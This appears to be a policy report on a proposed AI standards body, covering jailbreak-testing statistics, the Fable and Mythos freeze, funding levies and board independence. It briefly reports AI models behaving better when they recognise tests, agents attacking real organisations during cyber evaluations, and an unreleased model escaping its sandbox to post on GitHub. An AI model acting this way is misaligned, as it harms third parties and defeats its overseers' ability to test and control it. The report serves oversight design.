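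A bound of 1% also offers limited reassurance, because at that rate an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Establishing the hypothetical standard from the start of this report, dangerous help at most once in 1,000 attempts, requires 3,000 clean attempts, since a model that refuses 1,000 times in a row could still have a true rate of three in 1,000.

After a researcher reported a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) and said in June that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. To support that claim with 95% confidence, Anthropic would need about 300 attempts without a failure, and more if a few got through, as its wording suggests they did. Anthropic did not give the number of attempts, but it said the rare answers that got through would not be detailed enough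 to help an attacker. The figure covers only the reported technique, and an attacker could use another.

The main weakness of the arithmetic is that the rule of three assumes a random sample of situations, while attackers search for a prompt that works. Testers therefore have to search too, which they call red-teaming, and they have no formula for when to stop. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia's older A100 chips, on automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 to look for universal jailbreaks. These are tricks that get past the safeguards for a wide range of requests. To match that effort in 30 days, the body would need nearly 1,000 A100s running day and night for one family of models. It would be more sensible to check a sample of the developer's work and spend the rest of the time on attacks the developer hadn't thought of.

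### Report, decision and appeal

The report would need at least two versions. The developer needs enough detail to fix what went wrong, but without seeing the held-out questions, and federal agencies may need the full report. The public version would have to leave out anything that could serve as instructions for an attack, but it could give the types of tests, the number of runs and the failure rates, which outsiders need to judge how thorough the review was.

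The federal government finished its own voluntary framework for reviewing models on 1 August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had still not published it on 10 September. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had shown it to a selected group of technology companies but had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for its release. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, but not the rules of the procedure, because a small developer can hardly prepare for a review if it can't read the rules.

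The hardest choice is probably what counts as failing. The body can set an absolute limit, such as a complete working attack on a major browser, or it can ask how much the model adds to what people can already do with other tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took the comparative approach in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak gets zero to three points each for capability gain, the range of tasks it unlocks, ease of use and ease of discovery. Capability gain matters most. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing models and tools scores zero on that measure, whatever it allows in absolute terms. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

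Comparing a model with those already available makes sense for a single jailbreak, because withdrawing the model achieves little if its free competitors do the same thing. But if the body uses this comparison to approve new models, each release raises the baseline, so the next model can be slightly more dangerous and still add little risk. After ten releases, the body might have approved a model that it would have rejected at the start. An absolute limit for the worst dangers would prevent this, and the body could keep the comparison for lesser ones.

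The body also needs verdicts between pass and fail. It could let the developer release the model to a limited group, or make release depend on stronger safeguards. But stronger safeguards can block harmless requests, and Anthropic admits that its new classifier does this more often during routine coding. The review should therefore measure wrongly blocked requests along with dangerous answers. Otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to build a model that refuses many harmless requests.

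The developer should be able to appeal on the grounds that a test was faulty, that the testers marked it wrongly, or that they used a version customers will never get. People who took no part in the original review would have to hear the appeal, and they might order a retest with new questions. Seven days is short for this, but if an appeal could last for months, a rival might release a similar model in the meantime, and the developer would be under great pressure to abandon the review.

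Someone also has to decide what happens if the body hasn't reached a verdict by day 30. If the developer can then release the model, it has a reason to answer the testers' questions slowly. If the developer must wait, the body can delay any model indefinitely by not finishing its review. The best arrangement might be to allow the body one extension of fixed length and require it to give written reasons.

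### The freeze on Fable and Mythos

A review can't end on the release date, because outsiders will keep finding new ways round the safeguards. The clearest example is Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent the preceding weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, and no one had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing.

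Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it, without giving specific reasons, to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable a greeting about once a minute, and it got its last reply just before 10 that evening, about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

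The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). They had found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Many weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak would score zero for capability gain on the Frontier Model Forum's scale.

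Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. The government has never published its reasons, so it is hard to judge whether officials overreacted or knew something that Anthropic doesn't mention. The only partly independent check came from researchers at CAISI, who tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

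On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable came back the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. According to DW, Lutnick added that his department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. It's difficult to see how Anthropic could tell in advance whether it risked another freeze.

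A 30-day review might not have prevented any of this. Government testers had already examined Fable before its release, and the Amazon researchers still found something new. Anthropic and the government lacked a procedure for the days after release that set out how to confirm and rate a reported jailbreak, how long the developer has to fix it and when the authorities can withdraw the model. Anthropic has since promised to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and take immediate countermeasures in the most severe cases. A standards body could turn promises like these into deadlines that are the same for every developer.

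### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the freeze, officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and it agreed. OpenAI had been discussing the model with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). From 26 June, only about 20 partners could use GPT-5.6 (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the government approved them one by one, which had never happened before with an American frontier model.

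CAISI tested the model during those two weeks, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. According to Quartz, Altman said the process involved Lutnick, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director, and called it a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. He wrote on X that he had no objection to extensive testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

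Accounts of what the government did seem to conflict. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", because the executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing and every test was voluntary. Yet a week earlier Lutnick had written about working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight, so it probably didn't feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary test.

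The improvised reviews were fast. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to public release in 13 days, and the Fable freeze lasted less than three weeks. Both were shorter than the 30 days Hassabis proposes, and a formal procedure might well have taken longer.

Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using, which is worse for most businesses than waiting for one. These customers included security teams that used the models to find flaws in their own systems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the episode, warns AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality, an expense that has little to do with whether a model is safe. The public got no failure rates, list of tests or explanation of the verdicts, so the next developer has almost nothing to learn from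 and will have to negotiate from the beginning.

### What drug approval suggests about deadlines

A fixed deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it may also push reviewers to approve something they haven't finished checking. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Since 1992 it has worked under deadlines agreed with the drug industry, in return for the right to charge companies fees. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months.

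Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other approved drugs. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US label, or was withdrawn for safety reasons. In their first figures, 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

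The FDA objected immediately. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and that a senior official pointed out that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline anyway. Carpenter then admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed several too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

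The gap shrank from almost five to one to three to one. The corrected percentages come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few mistakes in the records make a real difference. A gap of this size would still be unlikely to arise by chance alone. The harder problem is that the deadline may not have caused the gap, because reviewers don't assign drugs to it at random. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to assess, so it is more likely to still be under review in the final weeks, and it is also more likely to cause trouble later.

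In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis that again found a link between time pressure and later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed it in *Time Enough for Safety*, saying that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result) and that the data contained clear errors. After correcting for both, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was fully neutral.

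The evidence is therefore suggestive at best, but an AI standards body could take some simple precautions. It could record how close to the deadline it made each decision and later check whether the late approvals turned out worse. The extension for unfinished reviews would also help if reviewers aren't penalized for using it. Thirty days is a tenth of the FDA's ten months, so reviewers of AI models would have less time to notice a problem. But a developer can change or withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic showed, while patients would already have a bad batch of pills at home. The case for missing a deadline rather than rushing a review is strongest for open-weight models, because no one can recall them after release.

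### Test accidents and models in internal use

Even with plenty of time, more testing won't solve every problem. For example, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Testing can also cause harm. A cyber test has to give the model realistic tools and targets, and if the testers don't isolate it properly, the model may attack something real. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. According to Kahn's newsletter, Hugging Face said it had turned to a Chinese AI model to defend itself because the safeguards on American models hindered its work. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during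 badly configured evaluations, and by 10 September CBS News had published a report of a fourth incident.

A standards body would run tests like these all year on increasingly strong models, some of them without safeguards. It would need its own rules on isolation, someone monitoring the tests with the power to stop them, and insurance or public money to compensate anyone hurt. It would also have to report its own accidents, because developers would soon stop cooperating with a body that demanded candour from them but hid its own mistakes.

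The most serious gap is that a review before release comes too late for anything that happens inside the company. Developers use their new models for research, programming and building the next model for months before customers see them. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub was unreleased. OpenAI noticed, suspended the model's use and built new safeguards, but under the 30-day plan, no outsider would have had a reason to look at the model yet.

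The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observed in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that this has outpaced some of the ways companies manage them. The White House accord of September partly addresses this, though both the accord and its signatories' later commitments are voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls that monitor models during training as well as after deployment, and an internal team to check that the controls work. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to publish a plan by the end of December for technical controls to stop models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech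 Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, Australian ministers announced in November that they would go further and legislate to require security controls at every stage of development, independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). They have not yet published a draft law or said which companies it would cover.

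A US standards body could start its review earlier, when a company first uses a model internally. The developer would notify the body when a model that seemed likely to reach the threshold began working with access to the company's code or the internet, and the body would then run a short set of tests for escape attempts and deception. The longer review would still come before release. Developers would dislike giving outsiders an early look at their most valuable secrets. A model can also change a great deal between the two reviews, and the additional testing would require paying for more runs, machines and specialists.

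## Paying for the body

Hassabis wants industry to pay for the body's salaries and computing, but he doesn't say how much money it would need. The best starting point for an estimate is what governments already spend on testing.

### What existing testers spend

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is a small part of the $1.85 billion that went to CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Washington think tank IFP estimates CAISI's yearly budget at closer to $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

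Britain spends much more. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound). The government department responsible for it planned to cut this to £60 million a year until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, that would bring the institute's funding to £100 million a year.

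| Body or proposal | Money per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10M from Congress; about $15M with the loan |
| CAISI under a House bill, H.R. 9363 | $20M |
| CAISI in the White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27M |
| CAISI able to do all its assigned work, as IFP estimates | $84M |
| CAISI's eventual needs, according to the bill's sponsor | Close to $100M |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | £66M |

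IFP also estimated that a minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million. It could run basic tests for the worst risks but would have little capacity to work with industry or other governments. The White House request would pay for roughly this version. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that alarmed Washington in the spring.

### An estimate for a new body

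IFP's figures assume a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington. Benefits and overheads bring the cost of each employee to about $350,000. IFP says senior researchers would need more, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI wants can easily earn more in the private sector. The difference is hard to estimate, but The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock-based pay alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee at OpenAI.

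A standards body probably doesn't have to match that, because some researchers will accept less money for public-interest work or come for a year or two. If the full cost of a technical employee were $1 million, 120 of them would cost $120 million, compared with $42 million at IFP's rate.

Existing budgets are a poor guide to the cost of computing. IFP sets aside 8% of its staff and overhead costs for computing, or less than $6 million a year. The budget of Britain's AI Security Institute excludes much of the computing it can use, since it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public machines.

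Testing 20 behaviours with and without safeguards, as in the earlier example, would take 12,000 six-hour runs, or 72,000 hours of model use per review. At $10 to $100 an hour, a review would cost roughly $0.7 million to $7.2 million. Automated red-teaming would add to this. The 700,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI used for it on GPT-5.6 would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour.

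Suppose the body does 25 reviews a year and spends $2 million on computing for each. Its budget could then look like this:

- $120 million for 120 technical staff
- $7 million for 20 support staff at IFP's rate
- $50 million for computing
- $23 million for secure premises, laboratory trials, outside specialists and insurance

The total is $200 million, about 20 times what Congress gives CAISI. The pay and computing figures are assumptions, and either could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

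The developers could easily afford to pay for the body. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $185 million a day. About 80 minutes of that revenue would cover CAISI's annual appropriation, and little more than a day's would pay for the whole body for a year.

### Who can cut off the money

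#### Voluntary dues

A body funded by voluntary dues can start quickly, because it needs only an agreement among its members. SAFA would presumably begin this way. But any member can stop paying, and the body's managers will know this when they decide whether to fail a large member's model, even if the member makes no threat. Voluntary dues also reward companies that stay out. Meta, for example, would benefit from any public trust the body created, without paying for it.

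Developers can also contribute in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. A testing body could save a lot of money this way, but a donor can withdraw credits as easily as dues and can probably see how the recipient uses them. It would be safer to make free access for testing a condition of every review and not count it as a contribution.

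#### FINRA's fees and fines

Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong to FINRA, so a broker that stops paying has to leave the business. FINRA's fees, which are based on each member's revenue, staff and trading, bring in more than $1 billion a year, and FINRA files any changes to them with the SEC. A single firm can't cut off this funding, but the large firms together can lobby against a fee increase, and the SEC can refuse one.

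Fines make up a small part of FINRA's income in most years. FINRA's policy is not to spend them on salaries, and its board must approve how they are spent. This is a sensible precaution, because a regulator that needs fines to pay its staff has a reason to find violations.

FINRA's fees are compulsory, yet Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that pay them. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay one every few years than spend what it takes to comply. Neither criticism proves that the fees cause the leniency, but a regulator can evidently be too lenient even when its members cannot leave.

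#### The audit regulator's levy

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Most of its money comes from the listed companies, in proportion to their market value, rather than from the audit firms it inspects. Brokers pay a smaller share. Its budget for 2025 was just under $400 million.

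If a company doesn't pay the PCAOB's fee, its auditor isn't allowed to sign off its accounts. The PCAOB's penalties fund scholarships for accounting students, so it doesn't profit from imposing them. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget every year and can cut it. Congress can abolish the PCAOB altogether. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have done so and moved its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds.

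The AI equivalent would be a levy on large business customers. Developers might bear some of the cost through lower prices, but they couldn't withhold the money. The drawback is that someone would have to identify and bill thousands of customers, while a levy on developers would need perhaps ten invoices.

#### Drug companies' user fees

The FDA charges drug companies for reviews. In fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. Companies also paid an annual fee of about $442,000 for each approved product it covers. By law, the annual fees are meant to bring in 80% of the programme's fee revenue and the application fees 20%, which makes the FDA's income steadier when companies submit fewer drugs than expected.

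Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current arrangement runs out in September 2027. The FDA negotiates the terms with industry before each renewal, which is how it came to accept the review deadlines. A single drug company can't stop paying, but the industry as a whole can bargain over how the FDA works at each renewal. The law also stops the FDA from collecting the fees if Congress cuts the agency's ordinary funding below a set level, so that the fees add to public money rather than replace it.

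#### Appropriations by Congress

If the body is publicly funded, no developer can punish it by leaving, but Congress could easily set its budget too low. CAISI has broad support, and the House science committee backed H.R. 9363 unanimously, but the bill gives CAISI only $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have voted for the increase.

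The administration can find money without Congress. IFP points to NIST's main research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of which is flexible, and to a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. But if officials move this money into a testing programme, they or their successors can move it out again. IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for some of NIST's work. CAISI would still need public money for its core tasks, and gifts from developers would have the same weakness as voluntary dues.

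### Dividing $200 million among five developers

The formula for a levy matters almost as much as whether the levy is compulsory. A levy based on revenue charges each developer a share of the body's budget equal to its share of all developers' total revenue.

In the table, five imaginary developers together pay the $200 million budget and submit 25 models. Developer B's revenue is about what Anthropic would earn in 2026 if it kept up its average pace from January to September. Such interim figures are normally unaudited. The other revenues and all the review numbers are invented.

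| Developer | Revenue | Reviews | Equal shares | By revenue | By reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60B | 7 | $40M | $80M | $56M |
| B | $45B | 9 | $40M | $60M | $72M |
| C | $30B | 4 | $40M | $40M | $32M |
| D | $12B | 2 | $40M | $16M | $16M |
| E | $3B | 3 | $40M | $4M | $24M |
| Income lost if the largest payer leaves | | | $40M | $80M | $72M |
| Hole after savings on its reviews | | | $22M to $36M | $66M | $54M |

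The body saves little when a developer leaves, because its only saving is the computing for that developer's reviews, at $2 million per review. It still has to pay its staff.

Equal shares limit how much the body depends on any one company and leave the smallest budget gap if one withdraws. They also place a heavy burden on developer E, which would pay 1.3% of its revenue while A would pay less than 0.1%. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, asked "who gets to participate". With equal dues of $40 million, the participants would mostly be large companies.

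Charging per review would make the developers that cause the most work pay the most, which seems fair. It would also let a developer save $8 million by presenting a new model as an update to an old one, and E would still pay a much larger share of its revenue than A. The body could instead combine a small fee per review, which might discourage careless submissions, with an annual levy that raises the rest of the money, much as the FDA does.

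A levy costs every developer the same 0.13% of revenue, so it is the easiest for small companies to bear. It also makes the body most dependent on its biggest payer. If A left a voluntary scheme, the others would have to cover $186 million, and B's bill would rise from $60 million to $93 million, giving B a good reason to leave as well.

Capping each developer's payment at 30% of the budget would reduce the largest possible loss of income from $80 million to $60 million. A and B would each pay $60 million, C about $53 million, D about $21 million and E about $5 million. However, C would pay a higher percentage of its revenue than A.

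The choice of revenue year also makes a big difference. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion. Its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 15 times that. A levy based on the previous calendar year would have charged Anthropic as a fairly small company throughout 2026. The body could instead use the latest four quarters, send a provisional bill, and correct it once the audited accounts arrive.

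Profit would be an even worse basis. Anthropic would have owed nothing, because it reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, much of it from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar contracts.

Any levy on revenue would be hard to apply to Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. If the formula counted the whole group's revenue, Google would pay for nearly everything until it reached a cap. If it counted only revenue from AI, Google would have to decide how much of its search income comes from AI, and would have a strong incentive to choose a low figure. The law would have to define AI revenue or use another measure, such as the computing power each company uses for its models.

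### An experiment on who pays the inspector

The best evidence on how payment affects inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

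The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors didn't know in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

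Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their chimneys, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more honestly on the factories assigned to them than on those that had hired them, so it is unlikely that the researchers just happened to get better auditors.

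Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much factories differ from one another), with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. An honest report was evidently enough to make some owners buy cleaner equipment or properly run the equipment they had.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. Random assignment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements may each have mattered, and the bonus for accuracy may have helped in the second year. A body that copied only the pool might get much less benefit.

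AI evaluators have the same conflict of interest as the auditors of Gujarat's factories, because going easy on a developer could help them win another contract. Under the White House accord, companies are choosing their own auditors, much as factories did in Gujarat's control group. SAFA could instead assign qualified auditors to developers and pay the auditors from its members' contributions, even before any law required it.

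The measurements carry over less well to AI. Soot has a legal limit, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney a few weeks later. But two competent, honest teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. The nearest equivalent to remeasuring the chimney would be for a second team to repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, with new questions of similar difficulty. This would work better for cyber tests, where an attack either succeeds or fails, than for biological ones.

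Another problem is that only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model well, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and enough auditors. An evaluator that displeased one large developer could lose much of its future business outside the pool. Random assignment also gives less protection when the developer knows it will get one of four or five familiar firms. If the body employs its own testers, they don't have to compete for contracts, but developers may try to cut the body's overall budget.

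### When industry money does the least harm

Industry money is least dangerous when developers have to pay it. A law could make payment a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States, so a developer couldn't save money by leaving after a bad result. Until such a law exists, the founders could pay for three years in advance, into a trust they can't withdraw the money from. For the example budget, this would cost them $600 million, and the body could fail a founder's model without risking next month's salaries.

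A published formula should set each company's share of the funding, since yearly negotiations would let developers discuss their reviews and their fees together. The money should go into one pool, from which the body pays its testers and outside auditors. No auditor should receive a fee from the company whose model it examines, though consulting contracts and shareholdings could still create a conflict of interest.

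The amount should also be the same whether a model passes or fails. Fees that depended on approval would be dangerous, and charges for retests could also distort decisions, because the body would earn more by failing models. But free and unlimited retests would let a developer keep trying until it passed by luck. The levy could cover one retest, with the developer paying only the computing cost of any others. Fines should go to the Treasury or to a fund for people harmed by AI systems.

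The formula sets each developer's share but not the total, and developers that can't avoid paying will lobby for a small total. The law could tie the total to prices and the number of reviews for several years at a time, so that cutting it would require a public decision. The body should also keep a reserve, since a payer can go bankrupt or fall below the threshold even when the levy is compulsory. A reserve of half a year's budget, or $100 million, would cover the loss of developer A's payments for about 18 months.

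## Keeping the board and technical staff independent

Compulsory fees would stop a developer from punishing the body by withdrawing its funding, but developers could still influence it by helping to choose the board, offering the testers jobs, or finding out in advance what the tests contain. The body needs separate rules against each of these, because even a fully independent board can do little about a developer that has already seen the tests.

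### Who chooses the board

Hassabis would give a majority of board seats to independent experts, such as Turing Award winners, and others to industry, government and open-source developers, he told Axios. His plan doesn't settle who would nominate the independent members, which may matter more than how many seats they hold.

FINRA's board also has slightly more public members than industry members. Of its usual 22 seats, 11 go to public governors, ten to the industry and one to the chief executive, so the vote would be tied if the chief executive sided with the industry. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. Public governors can't have significant business ties to brokers, but the board itself fills their seats, so the industry governors have a say in choosing them. Congress was stricter with the PCAOB, the audit regulator.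 The SEC appoints all five members, and only two of them may be accountants.

It is hard to say who counts as independent in AI. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Geoffrey Hinton spent about a decade at Google and Yann LeCun about a decade at Meta. Many professors depend on developers for grants or computing. A workable rule might require that most members have had no pay, shares, grants or free computing from any frontier developer for three years, and that people outside the industry nominate them. Open-source representatives should count as industry members, because some would work for companies whose models are just below the threshold and would be voting on where to set it.

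Members can also lose their independence after they join. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* of "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from the public's priorities. Limiting members to a single term and requiring them to declare their interests every year would help.

The three developers behind SAFA are drawing up the list of candidates themselves. 李 reports that they have also discussed David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist, for a senior post. Two of the possible scientific advisers show how easily conflicts of interest arise. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Barnes's organisation, METR, might want SAFA to accredit it as an auditor. Both know the subject extremely well and could advise SAFA without a vote.

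A board has probably failed if it goes for years without a serious decision against one of its largest payers. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted". According to Kahn, the consulting firm SLCG found that FINRA had labelled none in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises law firms that bring securities cases, but it is still suspicious that FINRA labelled no firms at all. The AI body would have to publish its decisions and how each member voted to make this kind of check possible.

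Nguyen and her co-authors (two of the three are former chief AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST) doubt that the make-up of a board is enough to keep a standards body independent. They want a separate organisation, with no funding from AI companies, to write the safety specifications. Industry money would pay only for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. If 20 of the 120 technical staff in the earlier budget wrote the standards, that work would cost $20 million a year, the amount that H.R. 9363 would give CAISI. Congress could pay for the standards and leave developers to pay for testing, which would cost much more.

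### Testers who may want a job at the developer

Almost everyone who can test a frontier model well has worked for a frontier developer or could get a job at one. If the body refuses to hire anyone who has worked for one, it loses many of the best candidates. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had worked for Anthropic. It would be more sensible to hire former developer employees and keep them away from their former employer's models for two years.

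The rule on shares has to be stricter. A tester who owns OpenAI stock has a reason to pass OpenAI's models and to fail Anthropic's, so the ban should cover every frontier developer and probably their main suppliers, such as Nvidia. New employees could have a few months to sell. An independent trustee could take over any shares they can't sell yet, but they would still know which shares they own, so they should stay out of decisions that could affect the shares' value.

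Conflicts of interest also arise when people leave for AI companies. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) describes what can happen when officials deal with such conflicts case by case. Clifford chaired ARIA, Britain's public agency for high-risk research, and planned to keep the post after joining Anthropic as its head of international affairs. A government department had reviewed the arrangement and approved measures to manage the conflict. Five days after he started at Anthropic, he said he would give up the chair. He called this his own decision, but the *Guardian* reported that senior MPs had forced him out. A fixed rule would have settled the question before he took the job. ARIA doesn't regulate Anthropic, so the same conflict would be much more serious for a tester at the standards body.

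The body could require six months of paid leave before a tester joins a developer. If 18 of the 120 technical staff leave each year and half go to developers, this leave would cost $4.5 million a year, or about 2% of the budget, at the earlier assumption of $1 million per employee. Paying people to wait may be the only practical method without a new law, because California, where most of the developers are, does not enforce most contracts that bar people from taking another job.

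Research on other regulators is mixed on whether such moves do harm. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) mostly found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher in their SEC cases, perhaps because winning demonstrated their skill. AI testers might behave like either group, so the body should record where its testers go and compare their last reviews with a second team's results. If testers repeatedly find fewer problems than the second team at the companies that hire them next, the waiting period is too short or managers aren't enforcing the rules.

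### The stolen inspection plans

The worst known case of this kind happened at the PCAOB. Each year, its inspectors choose a sample of a firm's audits and check them for mistakes. The firm isn't supposed to know in advance which audits they will inspect, since it could tidy up those files and neglect the rest. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had done badly in these inspections and wanted better results.

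In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect the firm for the PCAOB. He took confidential documents with him, including the list of audits that the PCAOB planned to examine that year, and shared the list with his new superiors. Another inspector, Cynthia Holder, passed him information while she was trying to get a job at KPMG, and then joined the firm. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB, then gave her the lists for 2016 and 2017. Wada had missed a promotion and also hoped for a job at KPMG.

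KPMG partners used the 2016 list to review the selected audits again before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, when someone inside KPMG reported it and the firm told the authorities. KPMG dismissed the people involved, including the head of its US audit practice. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018, and in 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle an SEC case that also covered cheating in staff training exams.

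The leaks at the PCAOB went on for about two years despite its confidentiality rules, and it apparently didn't notice them itself. The people who leaked had worked closely with KPMG and could see a better career there. Almost every good AI tester will be in the same position with AI developers. The body should make testers report job talks with a developer at once, and cut off their access to its tests and results the same day.

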